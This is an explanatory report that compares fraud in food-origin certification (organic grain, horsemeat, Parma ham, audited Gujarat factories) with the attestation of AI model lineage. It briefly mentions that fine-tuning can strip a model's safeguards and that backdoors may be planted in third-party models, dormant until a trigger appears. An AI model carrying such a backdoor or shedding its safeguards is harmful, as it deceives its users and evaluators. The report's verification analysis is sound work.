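# What fraud in food-origin certification implies for attesting the lineage of AI models

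## What do food-origin certificates and AI lineage attestations claim?

A food-origin certificate is an inspecting body's statement of where a food came from or how a farmer produced it. It might state that wheat is organic, or that soybeans grew on land where nobody cleared forest to plant them. An AI lineage attestation, a newer kind of document, is a signed statement about the history of an AI model. A model is a large file of numbers called weights, which its developer sets by training on many examples. The attestation records what those examples were, what further training followed, or which existing model the developer started from.

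The European Union has had common rules for organic certificates since 1991, so food certification has the longer track record. AI developers make statements about how they trained their models, but *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) points out that they rarely bind the statement cryptographically to the file it describes.

### What a buyer cannot check

Economists sort a product's qualities by when the buyer can judge them. Buyers can see price, size and colour before purchase, and they learn how canned tuna tastes by eating it. In 1973 the economists Darby and Karni added credence qualities, which, as the USDA Economic Research Service explains, consumers cannot evaluate even in use. Origin is a credence quality because consumers cannot tell soybeans from a cleared forest apart from soybeans from an old field by cooking or eating them.

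A company that sells bad tuna loses customers, but one that sells ordinary wheat as organic keeps them and collects the higher price, because no customer finds out. The threat of losing repeat business therefore doesn't deter this fraud.

Some origin claims are easier to check than others. *Chain of custody* (2020), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), distinguishes characteristics of a product from characteristics of its production. Cooking food at a low temperature is a fact about production that can show up in the food, but the absence of child labour and the identity of the primary processor normally do not. In this report, a *process claim* is a statement about how something came about, which may leave no trace in the finished thing, and a *product test* is a measurement of the finished thing.

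One sack of soybeans can carry some claims that a laboratory can check and others that it cannot. The Round Table on Responsible Soy (RTRS) is an association that certifies soy. RTRS (2023) caps genetically modified material in soy sold as non-GMO at 0.9%, which a laboratory can check by testing the beans for modified DNA. RTRS also certifies that growers cleared no forest, which testing the beans cannot show.

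The organic label is the standard example of a claim without a test. The European Court of Auditors states in *The control system for organic products has improved, but some challenges remain* (2019) that "there is no scientific test for determining whether a product is organic". Inspectors do test samples for forbidden substances, but the results are better at casting doubt on a label than at confirming it. The Court cites a survey of food samples from 2013 to 2015 in which 44% of conventional samples contained measurable pesticide residues, against 6.5% of organic ones. Suppose those shares hold for carrots, and a carrot is equally likely to be organic or conventional. If the laboratory finds no residue, the chance that the carrot is organic rises only from 50% to about 63%, because more than half of conventional food is clean too. If it finds a residue, the chance falls to about 13%.

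### Who vouches, and who pays

Testing the food can't settle the matter, so someone has to inspect the farm, and someone else has to check the inspector. In the EU's organic system, as the Court of Auditors describes it, a certifier (EU law calls it a control body) inspects the premises of farmers, processors and traders, checks their accounts, takes samples and issues certificates. The EU had approved about 250 of these bodies by 2018, most of them private. An accreditor examines each private certifier for competence, independence and impartiality. A national authority approves and supervises the certifiers and can impose sanctions, and the European Commission supervises the national authorities.

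Certifiers that the Commission directly approves to work outside the EU cover more than 80% of imports. The Commission supervises these certifiers in place of the national authority, mainly by reading their annual reports and the accreditors' assessments, and it may also send auditors.

Farmers and traders pay the certifier, and certifiers generally pay their accreditor. Shoppers pay a premium, sometimes a large one, but only part of it reaches the farmer. So the person who relies on the certificate neither chooses nor pays the inspector, while the person under inspection typically does both. The certifier inspects the field, the accreditor watches the certifier at work and reviews its files, and the regulator mostly reads reports about files.

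### One lot of soybeans

A certificate covers a farm, but what the buyer gets is beans, and between the two stand silos, ships and crushing plants that handle everyone's soy. The rules for keeping the claim attached to the goods on that journey form a *chain-of-custody model*. Four of these models matter here. (ISO lists a fifth, controlled blending, in which every batch contains a known percentage of certified material.)

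Suppose 100 tonnes of beans from one certified farm arrive at a silo that also takes in 300 tonnes of uncertified beans.

| Model | What happens to the 100 tonnes | What a seller may say |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | The silo stores and ships them alone | These beans came from this farm |
| Segregated | The silo mixes them only with beans from other certified farms | All these beans came from certified farms |
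| Mass balance | The silo pours them in with the 300 uncertified tonnes | 100 of the 400 tonnes leaving here count as certified, from mixed sources |
| Book and claim | The silo sells them as ordinary beans, and the farmer sells 100 credits to someone else | The buyer of the credits supports certified growing |

The physical guarantee gets weaker further down the table. RTRS notes that even segregated soy cannot be traced to a particular farm, because beans from different certified farms are freely mixed. Under mass balance, a customer who pays for certified soy may receive none. The silo operator only has to ensure that it sells no more certified soy than it buys.

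The RTRS rules apply that arithmetic loosely. A site may balance its books over a period of up to twelve months, during which it may sell more certified soy than it has already received, provided it has contracts for the missing deliveries. Unused claims stay valid for 24 months. RTRS also lets a company pool the accounts of several sites across a country, so that one site's certified intake can cover another site's sales.

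Book and claim requires no physical link between the certified crop and the product being sold. Each certified tonne earns the grower one credit, and a company on another continent can buy it to offset soy of unknown origin in its own products. ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026), the book-and-claim standard published in January 2026, calls such a credit a "transferrable instrument with entitlement to claim". The main danger is double counting. Once the farmer has sold the credits, the beans must be sold as uncertified, and inspecting them won't show whether this rule was followed.

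Exact wording matters in such a system. RTRS (2022) prescribes the sentences that sellers may use for soy that goes into biofuel under EU rules. A company whose whole product line uses segregated soy may write that the soy comes "from growers certified under the RTRS standard". For mass-balance soy the phrase is "from mixed sources", which a casual reader could easily take to mean several certified farms. The wording for palm oil varies similarly. Under RSPO (2022), the claims rules of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, companies may say that a mass-balance product "contributes to" sustainable production, and a book-and-claim buyer may claim to "support" it.

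Under an ISO rule that will be useful for AI, a company may use the same chain-of-custody model as its supplier or a physically weaker one, but not a stronger one. Soy that arrives as mass balance cannot leave as segregated, however carefully the buyer stores it, because information lost at one step cannot be recovered later.

### How a model comes to exist

AI models have supply chains too. Developers make models in four main ways, and all but pretraining start from models that already exist.

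*Pretraining* starts with random weights. The developer feeds in text a fragment at a time, has the model predict the next fragment, and adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. After trillions of fragments, the model can write, translate and program. This is usually the most expensive stage. The weights do not contain a list of the training texts, although models memorise some passages and can reproduce them.

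*Fine-tuning* continues training finished weights on a much smaller set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers. The developer may release a whole new file of weights, or only a small add-on, called an adapter, that holds the changes.

*Merging* combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging corresponding weights. It works best on models that share an ancestor. It needs no training data, so a merged model can have two parents without having a training run of its own.

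*Distillation* transfers a model's behaviour but not its weights. The developer asks an existing model, the teacher, questions, collects its answers, and trains another model on them. The developer may have access to the teacher only through a paid online service, and the teacher's owner may not know what the answers are for.

These steps can follow one another. Suppose a laboratory pretrains model A on web text. A health company fine-tunes A on clinical notes to make B. A hobbyist averages B with a sibling model and publishes the result as C. A start-up then has C answer a million questions and trains a small model, D, from random weights on the answers. The start-up can truthfully state that it trained D from scratch, and it may never have heard of the health company. D contains none of A's weights, yet most of what it learned came from A, and some of it perhaps from the clinical notes.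 Such chains are not unusual. Tan and colleagues describe current language-model systems as assemblies of third-party weights, adapters and datasets that automated pipelines fetch, often with incomplete or unverifiable records of how they were trained.

### Three claims and who wants them

A statement about a model's lineage can concern its data, its fine-tuning or its descent.

The data claim covers which texts, images or recordings a developer trained on. Tan and colleagues propose that it name each dataset with its version and a hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if the file does. The Data & Trust Alliance, an industry group, has proposed eight descriptive fields for datasets, including the source, the history of changes and the legal right to use the data, as a Cisco engineer explained in the Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*. Copyright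 holders have the most obvious stake in this claim. In June 2025 a US federal judge ruled, in a case that authors had brought against the AI company Anthropic, that training on books was fair use but that building a library out of pirated copies was not, so the company's legal exposure depended on how it had obtained its copies. Announcements of licensing deals work rather like book and claim, since they show that a developer paid some publishers but not what else went into the model or how the developer obtained it.

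The fine-tuning claim covers the examples, scripts and settings used to train a model further after its first training, and the file that resulted. Anyone relying on a safety evaluation needs this information, because the evaluation covers the model as it was when tested, and a short further training run can undo the model's safeguards. A buyer may also worry that someone along the way has planted a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a rare trigger appears in the input.

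The descent claim identifies the earlier model or models this one came from. Licensors want it because open weights often come with conditions. Meta's licence for its Llama 3.1 models, for instance, requires anyone who distributes a model trained on their outputs to begin its name with "Llama". Governments want it to establish national origin. Texas and New York barred the app of the Chinese company DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, but DeepSeek also publishes weights, and anybody can fine-tune them and release the result under another name. A rule against the original model can be applied to the new one only if somebody knows where the new one came from. Security teams want it because flaws can pass from a base model to models derived from it, sometimes unnoticed, and a recall requires a list of the affected models.

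Future demand for AI lineage attestations is uncertain. In April 2026, Data Leverage, a newsletter on data and AI markets, listed five possible sources: regulators, public and corporate procurement, insurers, consumers, and AI companies that want to stop others from distilling their models. The same essay acknowledges that buyers who care only about the quality of a model's answers can often just judge the answers. That seems right for someone who wants a note-taking app, but it doesn't help a novelist or a licensor, who cares about what went into the model.

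### Which of these resemble organic wheat?

Descent by fine-tuning or merging looks easiest to verify by testing the model itself. Pretraining starts from random weights, so two models trained independently should not end up with closely matching weights. A close match is therefore evidence of kinship, much as a DNA match is. But the examiner needs both sets of weights, and many companies keep theirs secret. Distillation is harder to test for because it leaves similar behaviour rather than matching weights, and two models can also behave alike because they learned from the same public text.

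Fine-tuning falls in between. Anyone with the weights from before and after can subtract one from the other and see that training took place, but the difference does not list the examples that caused it. Tan and colleagues stress that integrity checks of this kind cannot rule out a backdoor, even when the file matches its record.

Claims about training data are the closest to the organic label, and as with that label, tests are better at exposing a false claim than confirming a true one. If a model recites pages of a novel, it very probably trained on that novel, which is strong evidence against a developer who denies it. But a model that recites nothing may also have trained on it. Claims about how a developer obtained the data are even harder to test. A pirated e-book and a scan of a purchased copy can contain the same words, in which case training on either would produce the same weights.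 Evidence of how the data was obtained, like evidence of whether forest was cleared to grow soybeans, has to come from records or witnesses.

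## How have food-origin certificates been faked?

When only records and witnesses can support a claim, a fraudster only has to deceive the people who read the records. Sellers do this in five main ways: they sell ordinary goods under a real certificate, blend ordinary goods into certified ones, break the rules on land that a certifier has approved, change the description of goods as they pass through another country, or forge a document or use someone else's. Most large frauds combine several of these methods. The case that US prosecutors in 2019 called the largest organic fraud in the country's history used almost all of them.

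### Randy Constant's grain

Randy Constant, a farmer and grain trader from Chillicothe, Missouri, had certified organic fields in Missouri and Nebraska and owned an Iowa brokerage called Jericho Solutions. In December 2018 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud, the US federal crime of fraud by electronic communication. He admitted to at least $142,433,475 in grain sales from 2010 to 2017, the vast majority of them fraudulent. He had told customers that the grain grew on his own certified fields. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa, in *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison*, the grain was not organic because he had bought it from other growers, because the certified fields had been treated with forbidden chemicals, or because he had mixed organic grain with ordinary grain.

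The simplest method was to buy in grain and sell it under a certified farm's certificate. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) database showed customers whether a farm's certificate was in good standing but not how many acres it covered, as FeedNavigator reported in *US organic fraud lawsuits call attention to ongoing regulatory change* (2019). A farm could therefore sell any number of bushels under the same certificate. In 2016 Constant's sales equalled about 7% of the comparable organic corn grown in the United States and 8% of the organic soybeans. Over the whole period he sold more than 11.5 million bushels, more than 90% of which did not qualify as organic. Most of it fed chickens and cattle, so livestock farmers who had paid for organic feed sold meat that was wrongly labelled organic.

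The growers who supplied Constant knew about the fraud. Tom Brennan, James Brennan and Michael Potter farmed certified land near Overton, Nebraska, though none of them held the certificate. Constant paid them more than $10 million in total for grain that was mostly not organic, often because they had sprayed it. Their lawyer said that they "convinced themselves to look the other way", reasoning that they never misrepresented the grain to a customer themselves, according to The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Company implicated in organic grain fraud connected to similar incident in 2007*. A Missouri farmer, John Burton, sold Constant non-organic grain for more than the open market would pay. He also worked Constant's fields and often sprayed them, knowing that the rules forbade it, according to *Missouri Man Sentenced to Nearly Two Years in Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of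 Iowa, 2019).

Some of the false documents were submitted before any grain was grown. Applicants for organic certification submit a history of the land, and in May 2015 Steven Whiteside, who worked at Constant's fish farm, signed one for several parcels. He stated that he owned or farmed them and that nobody had used chemicals there for three years, but he had no connection with the land. Constant signed the same form as the applicant, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Missouri, reported in *Chillicothe Man Pleads Guilty to His Role in $142 Million Fraud Scheme*. A certifier who relied on such a form would issue an authentic certificate, and a buyer who called to check it would be told it was valid.

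Fraudsters also mix a little real organic grain into a load to mislead inspectors, which Doug Moyer, who studies food fraud at Michigan State University, calls "salting" in The Counter's *In the largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history* (2019). Tests can still expose a blended load. In 2007 a soybean processor, Nevada Soy Products, bought a railcar of beans from Constant's brokerage as organic. Laboratory tests found genetically modified material, which organic rules forbid, at levels as high as 20% in one sample. The processor lost about $100,000, and its certifier, the state of Nevada, complained to the USDA. Constant's company denied fault, and the processor never heard from the USDA.

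The *Kansas City Star* concluded in a report that the Associated Press carried as *Former Kan. ag businessman ran one of the biggest frauds in history* (2020) that Constant learned from the railcar incident never to pass off genetically modified grain as organic again. After that he dealt in conventional grain from unmodified plants, which a DNA test cannot tell from organic grain.

Accounts differ on how Constant was caught. The Cornucopia Institute, which campaigns against abuses of the organic label, wrote in December 2018 that a buyer's test for modified grain had caught him. The federal prosecutor Anthony Morfitt told the *Star* that a competitor had noticed Constant selling too much grain at too low a price. The competitor's tip is better supported, because Morfitt worked on the case and Cornucopia's own founder told The Counter in 2019 that the investigation began only because others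 in the industry had reported Constant. The story about the test may come from the 2007 railcar incident.

Agents searched Constant's house in June 2017, the same month *Successful Farming* magazine named him one of ten farmers to watch. They worked out the scale of the scheme from his records. His certifier, which he paid, had approved his farms for more than a decade, and he eventually gave up his certificate voluntarily.

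In August 2019 Judge C.J. Williams sentenced Constant to 122 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $120 million. Potter received 24 months, Burton 22, James Brennan 20, and Tom Brennan three months.

### Treated seed

Mark Haines, a farmer in Sigourney, Iowa, sold grain as organic that he had grown himself from treated seed. Organic rules prohibit treated seed, which seed companies typically coat with a pesticide, and Haines hid its use from his certifier, the Iowa Department of Agriculture and Land Stewardship. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2018, according to the IRS (2023). The buyers, who knew nothing of it, paid more than $6.5 million.

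If Haines sold only what he grew, his sales would have matched what his acres could produce, and a rival watching volumes, as Constant's did, would have noticed nothing unusual. He cheated at planting, on a few days of the year, and only someone who checked the seed or the seed invoices was likely to find out. The department revoked his certificate in 2018 for several violations and later helped federal investigators.

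He was sentenced to 33 months, but the sentence also covers a tax fraud in which he used false invoices and backdated cheques to conceal over $1.3 million of income, so it is hard to say how much of it was for the grain fraud. Most of the restitution was for the tax fraud. The court ordered him to repay $408,107 to the tax service and $25,233.44 to one purchaser of the crops, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Iowa, in *Sigourney Man Sentenced to Mail Fraud and Defrauding the IRS*.

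### Horsemeat on its way to becoming beef

The European horsemeat scandal involved a claim that is much easier to check, because a laboratory can identify the species of meat from its DNA. The fraud could last only until someone tested the meat. In January 2013 Irish inspectors reported finding horse in frozen beef burgers. Beef lasagne from a factory in Luxembourg contained between 80% and 100% horse, according to *Four sentenced in France for roles in horse meat scandal* (Food Safety News, 2019).

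The horsemeat in the lasagne came from Belgium, Romania and Canada. Dutch traders supplied it to Spanghero, a French meat processor, which sold it to Tavola, a subsidiary of the French company Comigel. Comigel's frozen meals went to companies across Europe. French prosecutors put the amount at more than 538 tons, according to the Associated Press in *France holds trial over horse meat found in frozen lasagna*. A supermarket at the end of that chain had its supplier's assurance that the meat was beef, and the supplier had the same assurance from the firm before it.

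At the Paris trial in 2019, the defendants disagreed about who had first passed off the horsemeat as beef. The lawyer for Johannes Fasen, a Dutch trader and an executive of the Cyprus firm Draap Trading, whose name reversed is *paard*, Dutch for horse, argued that Fasen had sold horse as horse, at a horse price. He said Spanghero had then sold it as beef for €1.50 a kilo more. The lawyer for Spanghero's former director, Jacques Poujol, replied that Poujol had not known what he was buying (Jarry 2019, Reuters). The court convicted both men, along with Spanghero's plant manager and an associate of Fasen's.

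In an earlier case covered by The Local, a Dutch court found that Fasen had spent two years buying horsemeat in Brazil and Mexico and selling it to French suppliers with papers that described it as halal-slaughtered beef. Fraud in a transit country generally works this way. The importer holds papers that match the goods, then resells the goods under a new invoice with a different description. The next buyer sees only the new invoice and would have to ask the importer, the one party with a reason to lie, for any earlier papers.

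American organic inspectors also worried about fraud in imported grain. The *Washington Post* reported in May 2017 that large shipments of conventional corn and soybeans from Turkey carried the organic label. Margaret Scoles, who runs the inspectors' international association, later told the *Star* that everyone had been watching the Turkish grain while the largest fraud went on in the Midwest.

Other meat traders forged papers more directly. A court in Den Bosch found that the Dutch wholesaler Willy Selten had processed at least 330 tonnes of horsemeat in 2011 and 2012 and sold it as pure beef, according to Reuters in *Dutch businessman behind horsemeat scandal gets 2-1/2 years' jail* (2015). It convicted him of "forging invoices, labels and written declarations", as quoted by Gulf News in *Dutch horsemeat trader jailed for two-and-a-half years*. Traders write these papers themselves, so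 Selten did not have to counterfeit anyone's seal.

In Britain, Andronicos Sideras, who owned a London sausage-making firm, and Ulrik Nielsen, a Danish meat trader, used forged labels to pass off a blend of horsemeat and beef as Polish beef. With Nielsen's British representative, they mixed 30,000 kg of horsemeat into 53,000 kg of beef trimmings over ten months of 2012, according to Food Processing's *Jail for horsemeat fraudsters*. The mixture was about 36% horse, far too much to be accidental. An environmental health officer examined twelve pallets at a plant in Northern Ireland, and two proved to be largely horse. The blocks of meat contained microchips that had identified two Polish horses and an Irish one.

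Not everyone in these chains was a forger. Dutch prosecutors accused two firms, Meatmaster and the cold store Vrieshuis Grolleman, of having "facilitated" the fraud by doing what a client asked without checking that it was correct, Food Safety Magazine reported. A cold store that prints the label its customer dictates probably doesn't think it is vouching for anything, but the next firm in the chain still treats the label as evidence.

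### Real certificates and false goods

In the organic cases the certificates were mostly genuine. Constant and Haines had genuine certificates, and so, it seems, did Bernard Saul, an Idaho farmer who went to prison in 2016 for selling far more organic alfalfa seed than his organic farm could have produced. Their customers could have checked every signature and seal and found nothing wrong. The certifier had approved a farm, and the fraud lay in selling goods that didn't come from that farm, or in what the farmer did between inspections.

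The USDA publishes the forged certificates it finds. It also told The Counter in 2019 that more than half the complaints it received were about businesses selling goods as organic with no certificate at all. But the frauds that ran to millions of dollars over several years used real certificates, probably because a buyer can expose a forgery by calling the certifier named on it, while the certifier would confirm a real one.

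### When fraud pays

For a seller who cares only about money, the decision comes down to a short sum. Let *G* be the extra profit from a year of fraud, *p* the chance of detection in that year, and *F* the penalty. On average, fraud pays when

*G* > *p* × *F*

If a seller gains $1 million a year from fraud and has a 5% chance of being caught each year, a $5 million fine has an expected cost of $250,000 a year, a quarter of the gain. To deter the seller, the penalty must exceed $20 million ($1 million divided by 0.05), because the fraud would last 20 years on average before being detected.

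The 5% is only an illustration, because nobody can count undiscovered frauds. A seller with a 5% chance of being caught each year has a 70% chance of going seven years undetected, so Constant's run is consistent with that rate and with many others. The $1 million gain is modest compared with real cases. A Minnesota farmer made more than $19 million in profit between 2013 and 2021 by reselling ordinary corn and soybeans as organic, according to Penn State Extension's *Protecting Organic Crop Integrity*. That gain was roughly $2 million a year, and at a 5% chance of being caught, a penalty would have to exceed $40 million to offset it.

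The *Star* estimated that Constant's grain was probably worth about half of what customers paid. On that estimate, the premium would be about $9.5 million a year, part of which went to his suppliers, and the penalty needed to deter the fraud would be about $190 million.

Courts do impose sums of that order, but cannot always collect them. Constant agreed to forfeit $128 million, but his lawyer said on the day of his plea that he was broke, according to the Associated Press story *Farmer pleads guilty to $140M in false organic grain sales*. Constant killed himself three days after the sentencing, and lawyers for his creditors found no assets to pursue. If a seller expects to have spent the money, the effective *F* is whatever will be left, which may be close to nothing. The USDA's own penalties are much smaller. In 2016 Yorgo Foods, a New Hampshire company that had sold products as organic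 without certification, agreed to a civil penalty of $880,000, of which the USDA held $540,000 in abeyance as long as the company behaved. At a 5% chance of detection, the remaining $340,000 would deter only a fraud worth less than $17,000 a year.

Prison changes the calculation because a bankrupt seller can still serve time. If *T* is the length of the sentence in years and *V* is what a seller would pay to avoid one year in prison, fraud pays when *G* > *p* × (*F* + *V* × *T*). Suppose the gain is again $1 million and the court can collect no money. A term like Constant's, a little over ten years, deters anyone who would pay at least about $2 million to avoid a year in prison. A person with a family and a good name in a small town might well pay that much. Haines's 33 months would deter only someone who would pay about $7 million or more. Poujol received 24 months with 18 suspended, and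 a six-month term would deter only someone who would pay at least $40 million.

Deterrence was weakest in the French case. At the margin Fasen's lawyer alleged, €1.50 a kilo, 538 tons would earn about €800,000. If the chance of being penalized were 5%, the penalty would have to reach €16 million to cancel out that gain. The law allowed ten years in prison and a fine of €1 million. The court gave Poujol six months and confiscated €100,000 found at his home, and the consumer group Foodwatch complained that this would not deter anyone.

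Fasen's history supports the complaint. In January 2012, a Dutch court sentenced him to a year in prison, three months of it suspended, for the halal-beef scheme. Spanghero's horsemeat trade began the next month and ran until December. An appeal later reduced Fasen's sentence to a suspended six months and a €50,000 fine. In January 2023, a Marseille court sentenced another 15 people over a network that sold horsemeat possibly unfit to eat, according to Food Safety News' *Sentences handed out in French horse meat trial* (2023).

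The formula also assumes that detection always leads to a penalty. A laboratory found genetically modified soybeans in Constant's railcar in 2007, but his business carried on, and his house wasn't searched until ten years later. Few organic fraudsters have faced criminal charges. If only half of detected frauds are punished, the $20 million becomes $40 million.

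## Why did auditors miss or excuse the fraud?

The obvious explanation is that producers such as Randy Constant pay their own certifiers. An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to adopt the client's view, a drift known as *auditor capture*. Two other explanations also fit the food cases. A producer can fool an honest auditor, because auditors mostly read documents and visit on dates the producer knows. Or the auditor has doubts but lacks the time, skill or legal power to pursue them.

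If fees corrupt auditors, someone else should pay them, but that won't help much if auditors check the wrong things on the wrong days. Mark Haines's case suggests that fees don't explain every failure. His certifier, a state agriculture department, had little to gain from keeping one farmer happy, and it still missed his treated seed for years.

### The ham certifiers

Parma and San Daniele are protected names for Italian ham. According to *Messing with Danish genetics* (Baan, 2018), the pigs must come from Italy, be at least nine months old and weigh at least 160 kg. In February 2017 it emerged that farmers had been supplying pigs of Danish Duroc stock, which reach the minimum weight in about eight months. About 140 farmers were involved, and the authorities seized some 300,000 hams that year. In August 2018 the news agency ANSA (2018) reported that prosecutors were investigating 103 people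 over San Daniele ham, including inspectors from the ham's own consortium, who may have taken part in the fraud.

Istituto Parma Qualità (IPQ) was the certifier for Parma ham. Caprotti (2022), a blogger who once worked for an Italian supermarket chain, quotes press reports that IPQ was suspended for six months in 2018 for failing to notice almost a million false hams. The ministry still authorised IPQ to check Parma ham in January 2019, according to a later decree (Italian Ministry of Agriculture, 2019). Four months after that authorisation, Italy's accreditor, Accredia, suspended IPQ's accreditation for three months (*Provvedimento sanzionatorio*, 2019).

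IPQ was hard to replace quickly. The producers' group, the Prosciutto di Parma Consortium, announced in *A new strategic plan for the Prosciutto di Parma PDO sector* that IPQ would go on certifying under the ministry's supervision while another body, CSQA, prepared to take over. CSQA was working on the new control plan before the ministry had authorised it.

In February 2022 CSQA got into trouble too, when the ministry's anti-fraud inspectorate suspended it for four months for "repeated violations" of its control plan, according to an article from the consumer magazine *Salvagente*, reposted on giuseppecaprotti.it as *This is the sequel to Prosciuttopoli*. The inspectorate had counted 14,596 out-of-weight batches in the protected supply chain between January and November 2020. CSQA's *29/05/2023 Episode* (2023), a reply to a television investigation, describes the suspension as a period of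 supervision that ended in June 2022 with all of CSQA's functions confirmed.

Anyone with a scale can check a pig's weight, so the lack of a test doesn't explain why these certifiers failed. The trouble continued after the certifier was replaced, which suggests that the arrangement was at fault and not just one firm. But the case can't show which part of the arrangement was at fault, because the ham producers' influence over the choice of certifier, a habit of relying on farmers' paperwork and a shortage of inspectors would all have looked much the same from outside.

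### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' fees comes from pollution audits of factories. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) reported a two-year field experiment they ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, India. Highly polluting plants there had to commission an audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator.

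The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. A firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. Despite these safeguards, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

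The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the old rules and, at random, put the other 233 under new ones:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the *back-checks*. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
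- In the second year pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also back-checked plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but 59% of the back-check readings were over it. The auditors had put 73% of the plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, where the back-checks found only 19%. They seem to have written down whatever number would pass without drawing attention.

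Across all pollutants, about 56% of back-check readings at these plants met the legal limit, but auditors reported compliance 29 percentage points more often. The new rules cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of auditors' dust readings at treated plants still fell in the suspicious band, compared with 14% of back-check readings.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. A firm's competence doesn't change between clients, so lack of skill can't explain the false reports.

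About six months after the last audits, treated plants were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, almost entirely because of lower water pollution. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. The regulator's enforcement pattern probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. An honest report therefore carried little risk of a severe penalty for a moderately dirty plant. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300 per plant.

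The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution at treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus had an effect of its own, but other things could have changed at the turn of the year. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers, and if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work.

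The package also paid auditors more, but the researchers' estimates suggest that the higher fee alone, without the removal of the conflict of interest, does not explain why it worked. Doing the job properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the fee rose by only 21,000. On average, auditors who started measuring therefore made less than they would have by taking the higher fee and inventing the numbers. Fear of losing the work, or the prospect of the bonus, must have been much of the reason they started measuring.

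### What carries over to food

Food certification has the same conflict of interest, since most producers also pick and pay their certifier. Nothing about farming prevents a regulator from assigning certifiers at random and paying them from a common fund that every producer pays into.

Back-checks are harder to transfer. A second engineer could repeat a pollution reading days later because the plant was still running. On an organic farm, a second inspector can remeasure the fields and recheck the seed invoices, but can't watch last spring's spraying. Horsemeat is easy to back-check, while soybeans from cleared land have to be checked with old satellite images. If the parts of the package depend on one another, a food regulator who adopts the new payment rules without effective back-checks might see a much smaller effect than Gujarat did.

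The other difference is that the Gujarat plants were legally required to be audited, although roughly 30% filed no report in a given year. A farmer who dislikes an assigned organic inspector can leave the scheme and sell the crop as ordinary grain. That may be fine for shoppers, but a label funded by its members' fees would have to accept losing some members. The researchers caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, though they believe the core problem exists in every market for third-party audits.

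### Comparing audits as they happened

Audits of suppliers to international brands also provide evidence on whether it matters who pays. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) covers nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. The auditors were checking compliance with codes of conduct, not the origin of food. They reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the audit team had visited that supplier before, had less training or experience, or was all male.

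The results on payment and repeat visits are consistent with capture, and the result on training supports the view that some auditors don't know what to look for. But the researchers counted only the violations that auditors reported, so the data alone can't show whether suppliers who volunteer to pay get more lenient auditors. Those suppliers may run better factories, and a supplier on its second audit may have fixed the problems found in the first. The results do agree with those from Gujarat, where back-checks provided the measure of actual conditions that this study lacked.

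Credit rating is another parallel. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated, the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake.

### Known dates and self-written records

Haines's certifier would have needed luck to catch him. If treated seed is visible on five days a year and an inspector comes once a year on a random day, the chance of seeing it is 5 in 365, or 1.4%, and about 5% over four years. If the farmer knows the date, the chance is close to zero. Monthly surprise visits would raise the four-year figure to 48%, but few farms could afford them. Asking for seed invoices is much cheaper, but Haines used false invoices in his tax fraud and might have forged those too.

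Gujarat provides a partial test of how much announcing visits matters. Under both sets of rules, auditors arranged their dates with the plant in advance, while back-checkers came unannounced. A plant could have run its filters only on audit days, which may explain some of the gap between the auditors' readings and the back-checks. But most of the gap disappeared under the new rules, when plants still knew the date, so advance notice can't have been the main problem in Gujarat. It probably matters more on a farm, where a forbidden act may be over in a day.

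The evidence on documents comes mostly from individual cases, such as the false land history that Steven Whiteside signed for Constant. The Parma PDO rules require at least half of the pigs' feed to come from the protected area. A television investigation in November 2024 alleged that CSQA accepted farms' own declarations about this without checking in the field, according to giuseppecaprotti.it's *The Csqa does not check that Parma PDO feed complies with specifications*. If so, a farmer could buy cheaper feed from elsewhere and hide it with a false declaration.

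### Certificates without visits in China

CCTV News' *斩断虚假认证黑色产业链！市场监管总局公布6起典型案例* (2026) reports six cases against certifiers that China's market regulator published in September 2026. Where the descriptions name a product, it is power banks, batteries, or wire and cable, and most of the other certificates were for companies' management systems. None mentions food, but the cases are useful here because the regulator described how the auditors cut corners in detail that food authorities rarely give.

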